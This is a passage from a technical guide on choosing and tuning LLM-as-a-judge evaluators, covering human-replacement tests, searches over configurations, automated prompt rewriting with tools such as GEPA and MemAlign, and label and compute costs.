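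4. It subtracts a margin, *ε*, from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. A paired t-test shows whether the evaluator's figure is significantly higher than the person's reduced one. If so, the evaluator "wins" against that person.
6. The team repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The evaluator passes if it wins against at least half of them.

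Suppose that, in 100 comparisons, the evaluator does better than the first annotator on 20, the annotator does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The evaluator then does at least as well as the annotator 85% of the time, and the annotator does at least as well as the evaluator 80% of the time. If the annotator is an expert, the test statistic is (−0.05 − 0.20) ÷ 0.059 = −4.2, so the evaluator clearly wins.

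If the results were swapped, so that the annotator did better on 20 comparisons and the evaluator on 15, the statistic would be (0.05 − 0.20) ÷ 0.059 = −2.5, and the evaluator would still win. The evaluator would not win with the crowd-worker margin of 0.1. Passing the test therefore means that the evaluator isn't much worse than a person. Because the choice of margin can decide the result, a team should choose it before looking at the data.

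Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some type of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which annotators compared chatbots' answers. With a plain prompt, no model beat any of its three experts, although GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. MT-Bench had only about two labels per comparison in this experiment, so setting one annotator aside usually left only one other person's label to compare against. That makes the results noisy, and a model tends to fail the test when they are. In a further experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew up to 100 comparisons and asked GPT-4o to reason step by step. It then beat 40% of the experts on average, still less than half.

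On SummEval, where the task was to rate summaries, GPT-4o mini beat none of the experts with a plain prompt, but beat 77% of them on average when the prompt included four labelled examples. When the best model for a dataset passed, it usually needed fewer than 100 items with a margin of 0.2 and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1.

The models were from 2024, and newer ones have passed the test on comparisons. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students compared 50 pairs of descriptions of what parts of a language model do. Gemini 3 Flash won against all three students. It averaged 89.7%, against 88.5% for the students, and because the test used a margin of 0.15, being about as good as they were was enough to pass.

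### When annotators label different comparisons

The test needs the same people to label every comparison, which is hard to arrange with crowd workers, who may stop after a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three labels per item, but anyone can provide them.

The procedure is a bootstrap that repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks three human labels for each, and calculates how well the labels agree, using a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. It then replaces one of the three labels with the evaluator's verdict and calculates agreement again. The evaluator passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

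In MultiPref, for example, agreement among people was 0.28, so disagreement was 0.72 and the margin was about 0.07. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised average agreement to 0.33, which suggests the model was closer to the shared opinion than a typical annotator was. Replacing a person with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, lowered it to 0.12.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the evaluators that were better than people, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the worse ones. The results barely changed when each simulated annotator labelled only one item, so a team can spread the work over many people. About 100 items with three labels each, or 300 labels in all, is a reasonable minimum.

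They then tested 18 language models on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt, and in 95 when the researchers counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each model. The higher figure is probably partly due to luck, since each model had several chances to pass.

The test stops working when people hardly agree. The margin grows with human disagreement, and in the simulations even random verdicts could pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below this threshold, including one of generated speech at 0.01 and one of generated video at 0.04. When agreement is this low, a team should work on its guidelines or reconsider what it asks annotators to judge before buying more labels.

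## Selecting an evaluator from a fixed list of configurations

AlpacaEval's developers chose their evaluator by comparing a handful of prompts on the same human labels. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, compared 4,480 configurations, which cover every combination of these options:

| Setting | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 32B, 72B), Gemma 2 (9B, 27B) | 7 |
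| Temperature | 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 4 |
| Answer order | one order, or the average of both | 2 |
| Form of the verdict | letter of the better answer; five-step scale; one number from 0 to 1; a score from 0 to 10 for each answer; scores on five criteria | 5 |
| Worked example in the prompt | yes or no | 2 |
| Evaluator writes its own answer first | yes or no | 2 |
| Evaluator explains its verdict first | yes or no | 2 |
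| Output format | plain text or JSON | 2 |

The last five rows give 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 prompts, and the first three give 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 ways to run each prompt. All seven base models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

### Agreement or ranking?

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard (a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena) both check their evaluators by rank correlation. Salinas and colleagues tested whether that measure distinguishes good evaluators from bad ones by running Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with one default prompt. Each figure is based on 6,500 verdicts, and ± shows the standard deviation.

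| Base model | Rank correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 42% ± 0.6 |
| 7B | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 45% ± 0.6 |
| 32B | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 48% ± 0.6 |
| 72B | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 50% ± 0.6 |

Agreement counts ties as a third verdict, so random guessing scores 33%. On this measure, the two largest models differ by two points, more than twice the standard error of the difference. Rank correlation puts them in the opposite order, but the gap of 0.02 is far smaller than the noise. Rank correlation is noisier because the 6,500 verdicts give 6,500 separate checks of agreement but only one ranking of 26 models. Salinas and colleagues therefore selected on agreement.

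### Three rounds

The labels came from a public release of 51,734 Chatbot Arena votes. Salinas and colleagues had a small language model rate the prompts, and kept those that were specific and met at least five of seven criteria, such as requiring problem-solving or knowledge of a subject. That left 6,548 comparisons. They used 3,548 for tuning and held out 3,000.

Running every configuration on the whole tuning set would have taken 15.9 million verdicts. They used *successive halving* instead, which gives every candidate a short test, drops the weaker ones and spends more on the rest. (Despite the name, they kept about a quarter and then a third.)

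| Round | Configurations | Comparisons for each | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | 400 | 1,792,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,440,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 3,548 | 1,419,200 |

The total is 4.65 million verdicts, less than a third of the full number. A good configuration could score poorly by chance in the first round, where the standard error is about 2.5 points, but keeping as many as 1,200 configurations reduces this risk.

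The researchers wanted evaluators both accurate and cheap, so they ranked configurations by *non-dominated sorting*. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and cost, and better on one of them. Suppose P has 48% agreement and costs $0.50 per 1,000 verdicts, Q has 45% and costs $0.20, and R has 44% and costs $0.30. Q dominates R, but neither P nor Q dominates the other, so P and Q form the top group, called the *Pareto front*. The procedure then removes that group, finds the front among the remaining configurations, and repeats until it has ranked them all. Within a group, it favours configurations spread out over the range of costs.

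This way, a team gets a set of evaluators at different prices and doesn't have to decide in advance how much a point of agreement is worth. Salinas and colleagues picked three from their set, the most accurate in each of three size classes of base model.

### What helped and what hurt

To see which options worked, they counted how often each one appeared in the 100 configurations with the highest agreement in the first round. They did this separately for base models under 10B parameters and for larger ones.

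The base model mattered most, followed closely by the form of the verdict. Asking for a separate score for each answer worked best for both small and large models. Averaging the results from both answer orders also helped, while a higher temperature hurt. JSON made little difference. Asking the evaluator to explain its verdict or write its own answer first lowered agreement, although many developers add these steps to improve it.

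A worked example helped the larger models but hurt the smaller ones. The example contains an error, and a correct one might have helped more. It asks for the square root of 81, and its sample explanation calls both answers correct even though one of them is 81.

These counts show which options appear in good configurations but not how many points each one adds. They all come from the same 400 comparisons, so the smaller effects could be specific to those prompts.

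Selecting on agreement didn't seem to make position bias worse. Among the 400 finalists, evaluators with higher agreement changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.79). Salinas and colleagues didn't check whether their selection favoured evaluators that prefer long answers or a particular style.

### Results on held-out comparisons

The researchers then tested their three chosen evaluators on the 3,000 held-out votes, where the standard error is about one point. They also used the test set of PandaLM, a model trained specifically for judging.

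| Evaluator | Agreement, Arena votes | Price per 1,000 | Agreement, PandaLM's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | – | 33% |
| Always the longer answer | 42% | – | 60% |
| PandaLM-7B | 38% | $6.00 | 62% |
| PandaLM-70B | – | – | 67% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 42% | $8.60 | – |
| Arena-Hard prompt with GPT-4o mini | 50% | $1.20 | – |
| Tuned, small | 45% | $0.21 | 67% |
| Tuned, medium | 47% | $0.48 | 78% |
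| Tuned, large | 49% | $0.48 | 76% |

On the Arena votes, the search found an evaluator about as accurate as the Arena-Hard prompt with GPT-4o mini for 40% of the price, but none that was more accurate. The price comparison slightly favors the evaluator it found, because the prices for the open models cover only rented computing time, while OpenAI's price includes its margin.

The table also has no row for an untuned prompt on the same open models, so we can't tell how many points the tuning added. A team running its own search should include its current configuration in the final test.

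Salinas and colleagues also checked rank correlation on 20 models. The medium evaluator scored 0.93, the large one 0.86, and Arena-Hard's original GPT-4 evaluator, which costs about $50 per 1,000 verdicts, 0.90. These results show that a much cheaper evaluator can rank models about as well, but the standard errors of 0.05 to 0.09 are too large to tell which evaluator is best.

### Fine-tuned evaluators on unfamiliar prompts

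PandaLM and JudgeLM did badly on the Arena votes. PandaLM-7B beat the longer-answer rule by two points on its own test set but fell four points below the rule on the Arena votes. JudgeLM only matched the rule. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to Arena's prompts being longer and more complex than the ones these models were trained on.

Other fine-tuned evaluators have similar trouble. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Prometheus 2 with Mixtral 8x7B, the model its developers started from. Prometheus 2 was slightly better on two easy sets of comparisons, but on a deliberately difficult set it scored 37%, below the 50% that guessing would give, while Mixtral scored 59%. *The Confident Liar* (2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuned evaluators behave more like classifiers for one task than like general evaluators.

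Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In the same tests by Liu and colleagues, the evaluator OffsetBias scored 80% on the difficult set, while its base model, Llama 3 8B, scored 44%. But a high score on the developers' own test set is weak evidence that a fine-tuned evaluator will work elsewhere, so a team should test it on its own comparisons before relying on it.

### A thousandth of what cost?

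The title of the study by Salinas and colleagues compares two computing costs. Their search cost about $2,160, for 4.65 million verdicts that took about 0.6 seconds each on chips that rent for $2.79 an hour. They estimate that checking 4,480 evaluators by AlpacaEval's or Arena-Hard's method would cost about $2.2 million, because each evaluator would have to judge 20 models on the full set of prompts.

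Most of this difference comes from the price of the base models. Arena-Hard's method would need 4,480 × 20 × 500 = 44.8 million verdicts, priced in the estimate at GPT-4's rate of $50 per 1,000. The search used about a tenth as many verdicts, each at about a hundredth of the price. With the same open models, Arena-Hard's method would have cost roughly $21,000. Selecting on agreement and dropping weak configurations early therefore reduced the cost by a factor of about ten.

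Neither bill includes labels, because Arena's visitors had already provided them for free. At $1 each, the 3,548 labels used for selection would cost more than the whole search, and all 6,548 would cost three times as much as the search. At $21.67 each, the rate for specialists in the earlier budget, all 6,548 would cost about $142,000.

Successive halving doesn't reduce the number of labels, because every configuration judges the same comparisons and the finalists need all of them. Saving labels requires a method that chooses which items people should label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) describes such a method for finding the best language model for a task. It needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

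### Base models and prompts in the Yale study

Liu and colleagues at Yale and Salesforce ran a similar comparison with more base models and more elaborate prompting. They combined 25 open base models with 15 *protocols*, each a prompt or series of prompts. The simplest protocol asks which answer is better. In others, the evaluator writes its own criteria, explains its reasoning or stages a debate between several roles. They tested all 375 combinations on 1,030 comparisons from four human-labelled sets, allowing only two possible verdicts.

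The base models' average scores ranged from 50% for Gemma 2B to 84% for Llama 3.1 405B, while the protocols' averages ranged only from 61% to 68%. The simplest protocol scored 66.2%, better than most of the complex ones. The best protocol, in which the evaluator analyses each answer separately before comparing them, scored 1.7 points higher.

The ranking of base models barely depended on the protocol. Their scores with the simplest prompt had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their averages over all 15 protocols. A team can therefore choose a base model using the simplest prompt and then test the other protocols on that model alone. For 25 models and 15 protocols, that takes about 40 tests instead of 375.

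Prompts don't transfer as well. Salinas and colleagues found that a prompt that suited one small model usually suited other small models, and likewise for large models, but different prompts suited the two groups. Liu and colleagues saw a similar split between strong and weak models. It is therefore risky to tune a prompt on a small model to save money and then use it on a large one.

Better prompting also helped strong models less. When Liu and colleagues picked the best protocol for each dataset, Mistral 7B gained 9.4 points on average and Llama 3.1 405B gained 3.2. Both gains are partly selection bias, because the researchers picked the best protocols using the same comparisons they used to measure the gains.

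Asking for an explanation didn't help in either study, and in the Yale study it lowered accuracy slightly, from 66.2% to 65.6%. Having the evaluator write its own answer hurt in the search by Salinas and colleagues but added about a point in the Yale study. Liu and colleagues had the model write its answer in a separate step, which may be easier for it than doing everything in one reply. Their comparisons also mostly test whether an answer follows an instruction, and having a correct answer available is more useful for that than for predicting Arena votes.

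The choice of labels can also change which prompt scores higher. With GPT-4o as the base model, the simplest prompt averaged 85.7% over the four sets and the Arena-Hard prompt averaged 83.0%. On MT-Bench alone, the Arena-Hard prompt scored higher, at 83.2% to 79.8%. That set has only 200 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but the AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts also scored higher than the simplest one there.

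### Do the findings hold for reasoning models?

Salinas and colleagues warned that reasoning models might change the study's conclusions. These models write out their working at length before they answer, and users can often set how much they do, a setting called *reasoning effort*.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a team that includes Salinas, turned the winning design into a software tool and tested it with newer base models, several of which can reason. The evaluator gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the tool converts the difference into a probability:

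**probability that B is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))**

If A scores 5 and B scores 8, the probability is 71%. Keeping these probabilities, instead of recording only a winner, brought the tool's estimates of models' Arena ratings closer to the human ones.

A later comparison of evaluators used 2,000 Arena votes about strong recent models. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the tuned prompt had a kappa of 0.17 and the Arena-Hard prompt 0.16. With GPT-5.4 nano, the tuned prompt and AlpacaEval's prompt both had 0.11. The test therefore detected no accuracy advantage for the tuned prompt, but with Gemini the tuned prompt cost $0.47 per 1,000 verdicts, against $1.14 for the Arena-Hard prompt. Across seven base models, the tuned prompt's kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.17. Skywork-Critic-70B, a fine-tuned evaluator, had a kappa of 0.08.

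All of these figures are low, partly because single votes on closely matched models are noisy. When Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 comparisons themselves, their kappa was 0.2. They write that the evaluators beat this, but the highest kappa in their results is 0.17. Rank correlation was again too noisy to be useful. The 95% interval for Gemma 4 31B, which tied for the best kappa and was the cheapest, ran from 0.36 to 0.91.

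The choice of base model matters much more when the labels record correctness than when they record preferences. Norman and colleagues tested 21 evaluators, whose kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench's human preferences and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench's correctness labels. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a team that chose it for its agreement with preferences would have a poor checker of facts and reasoning.

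Averaging both orders is still worthwhile for some new models. In the same tests, DeepSeek V3.2 favoured one position 59% of the time and GPT-5.4 58%, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference. Temperature seems to matter less than it did in the 2025 search. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 changed Qwen3-32B's agreement by at most 0.6 points, and *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports little effect.

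### How much reasoning to pay for

Reasoning helps some evaluators a lot and others not at all. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning raised the 4B model's RewardBench score by 10.5 points and used less than twice as much computation. Putting seven labelled examples in the prompt raised the score by only 4.5 points and used eight times as much. On safety questions, though, accuracy was 95% with a detailed list of criteria and 88% with reasoning.

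RewardBench contains a lot of maths and code, where checking an answer takes several steps. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that the gains from reasoning were concentrated in those subjects. On safety and general knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. This may be why asking for explanations did not improve agreement with ordinary preference votes.

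The effect of more reasoning also depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), giving Gemini 3.1 Pro about four times as much reasoning left its agreement at 84.0% and raised the price of 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests evaluators on recordings of AI agents using computers, reports that a smaller model with more reasoning often beats a larger one with less, at a lower price.

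*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on the simpler task of marking answers to difficult exam questions when given the correct answer. Changing the model moved accuracy by 1.2 points on average, changing the level of detail in the prompt by 0.4, and changing the reasoning effort by 0.1. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, but this is probably an overestimate because most of the marks treated as correct came from the evaluators' own consensus.

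The prompt had a larger effect on the kind of mistakes. With a short prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, compared with only 52% with a long, detailed prompt. Two configurations with equal agreement can therefore differ in how lenient they are, so a team should look at their errors before choosing between them.

### A shorter list

Few teams need to test thousands of configurations. They can start with two separate scores, both response orders and a low temperature, then focus on choosing the base model and the amount of reasoning. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, used 402 pass-or-fail labels to choose its evaluator from 11 configurations of four base models. It chose Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort and zero temperature, which was 84.3% accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning was more self-consistent (99%) but less accurate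 (75.6%).

With a list this short, successive halving is usually unnecessary. Twenty configurations judging 400 comparisons in both orders produce 16,000 verdicts. At $4.16 per 1,000, the highest price that Lushtaku and colleagues report, the verdicts cost $67, while 400 labels at $1 each cost $400. Dropping configurations early makes sense when verdicts are expensive. At the price of Gemini's high-effort proof grading, the same 16,000 verdicts would cost about $2,300.

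Several configurations will probably finish too close to the winner for 400 comparisons to separate them, and the team should then pick the cheapest.

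## Rewriting the evaluator's prompt from labelled examples

A search over fixed configurations can only find the best prompt someone has already written, but labels can also show what all of those prompts lack. If the evaluator keeps choosing long answers where annotators chose short ones, the team can add a sentence about length to the prompt. A language model can also do this editing, and several tools now automate the whole process.

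### One round of the loop

The tools differ in detail, but most repeat roughly the same steps:

1. Run the current prompt on labelled comparisons and calculate agreement.
2. Collect the comparisons where the verdict differs from the label.
3. Show some of them to a language model, together with the current prompt, and ask what the prompt gets wrong.
4. Have the model write one or more revised prompts.
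5. Score the revisions and keep one only if it beats the current prompt.
6. Stop when agreement no longer improves on a *validation split*, a part of the tuning set that the rewriting model never sees.

Suppose a bank has 300 labelled comparisons for tuning its support chatbot's evaluator. It uses 200 to find errors and 100 for validation. In one comparison, a customer asks how to freeze a lost card. Answer A lists three taps in the bank's app. Answer B lists the same taps, then explains how card fraud works. Annotators preferred A and the evaluator picked B. After seeing this and a few similar errors, the rewriting model proposes two new criteria:

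| Criterion | Agreement on the 200 | Agreement on the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old: "Prefer the more helpful and complete answer." | 66% | 67% |
| New: "Prefer the answer that lets the customer finish the task soonest. Reward extra information only if the customer needs it to act." | 71% | 71% |
| New: "If the question is about a lost card, prefer the answer that lists taps in the app." | 72% | 66% |

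The lost-card rule scores highest on the comparisons the rewriting model used, but it doesn't help with other questions. The bank should keep the rule about finishing the task.

The bank still can't be sure this rule is an improvement. If exactly one of the two prompts is right on 20 of the 100 validation comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, which is more than the four-point gain. The bank can use a small validation split to catch bad revisions, but not to measure small improvements, and it still needs its held-out set for the final result.

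Running the old prompt and 20 revisions on all 300 comparisons in both orders takes 12,600 verdicts. At $4.16 per 1,000 verdicts, the highest price in the JudgeArena tests, this costs about $52.

The rewriting model needs enough errors to find a pattern, but not so many that it produces only general advice. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tunes evaluators that can also judge images, shows the rewriting model at most ten errors at a time. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, cite research by Chu and colleagues suggesting that mixing different kinds of error in one revision makes the resulting rules less accurate. Annotators' written reasons also help, because "too long" gives the rewriting model more information than a vote for A alone. MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer*, a tuning tool, requires at least ten labelled items and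 strongly recommends including reasons.

### Drafting criteria from expert scores

*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft and Peking University, describes AutoCalibrate, an early version of the loop for evaluators that score single texts, such as news summaries. AutoCalibrate shows GPT-4 a few texts with experts' scores and asks it to infer the scoring criteria. It repeats this with different random examples to get a varied pool of draft criteria, then keeps the drafts that produce scores correlating best with the experts'.

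GPT-4 then received texts whose scores under a draft of the criteria differed sharply from the experts' scores. It could revise the criteria in any way, such as by paraphrasing them or adding a missing detail. In one case, the original criteria for fluency covered vocabulary, punctuation, repetition and tone. GPT-4 added that a summary should use the right genre and format, for example by not being a list of bullet points. The rank correlation with experts rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

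Average correlation rose from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom, a set of news summaries, and from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval. But the GPT-4 prompt used for comparison had no criteria, so the experiment can't show whether criteria learned from labels are better than ones a person could write quickly.

Liu, Yang and colleagues also tested the method without the refinement step. Across the ten quality measures they report, drafting alone provided about two thirds of the total gain, and refinement provided the rest. Eight to twelve examples were enough for GPT-4 to write a good draft, but choosing among the drafts required the full set of expert labels. The algorithm uses those same labels to draft, refine and choose the final criteria, so a team copying it should add a validation split.

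The finished evaluator is cheap to run because it needs only one GPT-4 call per text. G-Eval, an earlier GPT-4 evaluator, averages the scores from 20 calls per text and scored slightly lower on SummEval, at 0.514.

### MIPRO and GEPA

Newer tools mostly use general optimisers, which can improve a prompt for any task with a measurable score. Two of the best known, MIPRO and GEPA, are available in DSPy, an open-source library for building software around language models.

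MIPRO has a language model write several candidate instructions and sets of worked examples, then looks for the best combination. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples would give 100 combinations. MIPRO tests only some of them, using *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination to try.

In *INSTAJUDGE*, Jang and Silavong (2025) tested DSPy's Bayesian optimiser at J.P. Morgan Chase on four sets of 100 to 1,250 labelled items, including answers to users' questions and topics assigned to customer chats. They used GPT-4o to score eleven qualities of these outputs, and five-fold cross-validation to keep tuning and test items apart.

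Rewriting only the instructions barely helped. The median gain over the original prompt was 0.004, measured by correlation or, for qualities with categories, by F1 score (both have a maximum of 1). Only one score rose by more than 0.04. It measured whether a chat's topic was judged correctly as too broad, too detailed or about right, and it rose from 0.41 to 0.65. GPT-4o probably couldn't have predicted what level of detail the bank considered right.

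GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works more like the loop above. *MEMO* (2026), a study of language models playing games, describes the procedure:

1. Score the current prompt on some examples and collect written feedback on the results.
2. Have a language model use the feedback to write a new prompt.
3. Test the new prompt on a small batch and add it to a pool if it improves the score.
4. Choose the next prompts to revise from those that do best on different validation examples.
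5. Stop when the number of evaluations reaches a fixed limit.

The fourth step uses Pareto selection. If one prompt is right on most billing questions and another on most security questions, ranking them by average agreement might discard the security prompt. Pareto selection lets GEPA keep both and revise either one.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, applied GEPA to an evaluator of e-commerce chatbots, using conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5. The evaluator scored 500 conversation turns in order, and the researchers rewrote its prompt up to six times during the run. Each rewrite used only labels from turns the evaluator had already scored, so the results measure performance on new turns. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4 nano, the average error was 26% lower than with the original prompt.

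Price is rarely an obstacle. The software company Databricks reports in its *MemAlign* post that DSPy's optimisers cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes per run in tests on up to 50 examples. More computing doesn't always help, though. Kleinkop and colleagues ran SIMBA with the open model Gemma 4. SIMBA is a DSPy optimiser that adds a rule or an example at each step. The medium version used 18.7 million tokens, and the large one used 26.3 million without lowering the error further.

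A team should also check what its results measure. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that GEPA raised the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from 0 to 0.745. The original prompt was so unclear that GPT-4.1 mini gave every item the same verdict. But this kappa measures agreement between two models, so it could also rise if both adopted the same wrong rule.

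### Putting labelled examples in the prompt

A team can also add labelled examples to the prompt without changing the instructions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a case with 30 labelled items, of which 20 served as training examples and 10 as a test. The evaluator's average closeness to the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test had only ten items.

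Jang and Silavong had better evidence and a method for choosing the examples. They drew ten random sets of eight labelled items, each with roughly the same mix of labels as the data. They then ran the evaluator on each set and put the set with the worst results into the prompt, on the theory that the examples it got wrong would improve it most.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt with DSPy improved the evaluator on ten of the eleven qualities. The median gain was 0.098, compared with 0.004 from rewriting the instructions, and optimisation took less than half as long. Examples probably help because they show how strict the annotators are, which is hard to tell from an instruction to score helpfulness from 0 to 4 with no description of what earns a 2.

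This advantage may be smaller for comparisons, which have no scale to learn. When Jang and Silavong tried the method on JudgeBench's comparisons, overall accuracy rose from 46.5% to 50.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from knowledge questions, where they had 30 comparisons for tuning. Accuracy didn't improve on coding and fell slightly on maths, but each of those subjects had only six comparisons for tuning and fewer than 30 for testing.

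Examples also make every later verdict more expensive. A comparison with two 300-word answers takes roughly 800 tokens, so eight of them add 6,400 tokens to each prompt, while a rewritten criterion may add fifty. The team must also leave the examples out when it later measures the evaluator, because the evaluator could copy their labels.

### Learning written principles

A third option, between rewriting the prompt and listing examples, is to write a short set of principles that explains the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) proposed this method, which reverses Constitutional AI, where developers write principles and train a model to follow them. A language model suggests principles that could explain individual human preference labels, and the researchers group similar suggestions, test how well each one reproduces the labels and keep the best.

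A person can spot a bias in the labels much more easily in a list of principles than in eight pasted examples. If the list includes "prefer the answer that sounds more confident", the team has found such a bias and can leave that principle out.

Databricks' MemAlign combines rules with examples. An expert explains what is wrong with an evaluator's verdict, and a language model turns the explanation into a general rule, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language." The tool also stores the difficult cases. For each new item, the evaluator receives all the rules and the most similar stored cases.

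With up to 50 examples, MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03. Databricks reports that it did better than the DSPy optimisers on new questions about answer correctness and about equally well on the other tasks, including pairwise preferences. MemAlign often scored above 90% on examples it had already seen, but it can look those examples up, so these scores are a poor guide to its quality. Searching the examples adds about a second to each verdict.

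When experts had labelled five examples or fewer, their written feedback was slightly more useful than labels alone, but the difference narrowed as they labelled more. Asking for reasons is therefore likely to help a team with one busy specialist more than a team with hundreds of crowd labels.

Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, also at Databricks, used MemAlign on evaluators of machine-learning notebooks. About 50 labelled examples reduced the error by 74% to 89% on the three worst of nine qualities. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the worst results in any group tend to improve somewhat on a second measurement and the company was testing its own product.

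Some methods learn a full scoring guide, or *rubric*. Kleinkop and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write twelve rubrics at a time, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. They tested all twelve alongside the existing prompt and kept the best. Including the existing prompt matters because a new rubric can easily be worse than none. Darshan and Divekar cite a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which simple rubric generation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 13 points.

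### The health-coaching evaluator

Samsung has a chatbot that gives health advice based on data from wearable devices. Judging its answers takes people with a background in health coaching, so labels are expensive. In *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator that scores each answer from 0 to 3 on accuracy, safety and relevance to the user's information.

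The process started without any labels. In each round, a program ran the evaluator at four temperatures and on five paraphrases of each conversation. It chose conversations whose scores varied a lot, which suggested uncertainty, and spread its choices over different topics. Experts scored the chosen conversations. A language model then compared their scores with the evaluator's and wrote feedback, and another call to the same model rewrote the prompt.

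The researchers kept 40% of the data for testing and used labels for one thirtieth of the rest in each round. After five rounds, they had used labels for about 16% of the training conversations. Simpler ways of choosing conversations, such as random selection, required labels for 32% to 50% of them to reduce the error as far.

More rounds brought little benefit, and in some experiments the error began to rise. Zhen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and recommend stopping early, around the fifth round. They seem to have chosen this point from results on the test data. A team with few labels can't spare test data for this and would have to set aside some of its expensive labels for validation.

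Some of the improvement may also have come from learning the rating scale. Zhen and colleagues measured squared error, which penalises a harsh evaluator even if its ranking is right. Their sample prompt for SummEval uses a scale of 0 to 5, while the human ratings run from 1 to 5. Fixing a mismatch like this lowers the error but doesn't help an evaluator choose between two answers.

The method replaces labels with computing, so whether it saves money depends on the price of each. Under Zhen and colleagues' cost formula for the whole process, 1,000 conversations and three rounds require 100 labels, plus 27,000 extra verdicts to find the uncertain cases. At $4.16 per 1,000, those verdicts cost $112. That is worth paying if specialists charge $21.67 per label, since 100 labels then cost $2,167. If crowd workers charge $1 per label, the team could instead spend the $112 on 112 more labels.

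### A prompt tuned on 540 labels

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models distort facts that they take to be false. They had nine models turn short lists of facts, some deliberately altered, into sentences in four languages. They needed an evaluator to score more than 100,000 outputs from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the listed facts.

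The researchers labelled 540 outputs themselves. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the base model, they repeatedly rewrote the evaluator's prompt so that its scores would match their labels. They then froze the prompt, labelled another 108 outputs and tried the same prompt with other base models. The table shows weighted kappa and the share of scores that matched exactly.

| Base model | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 held-out items | Exact, tuning | Exact, held-out |
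|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

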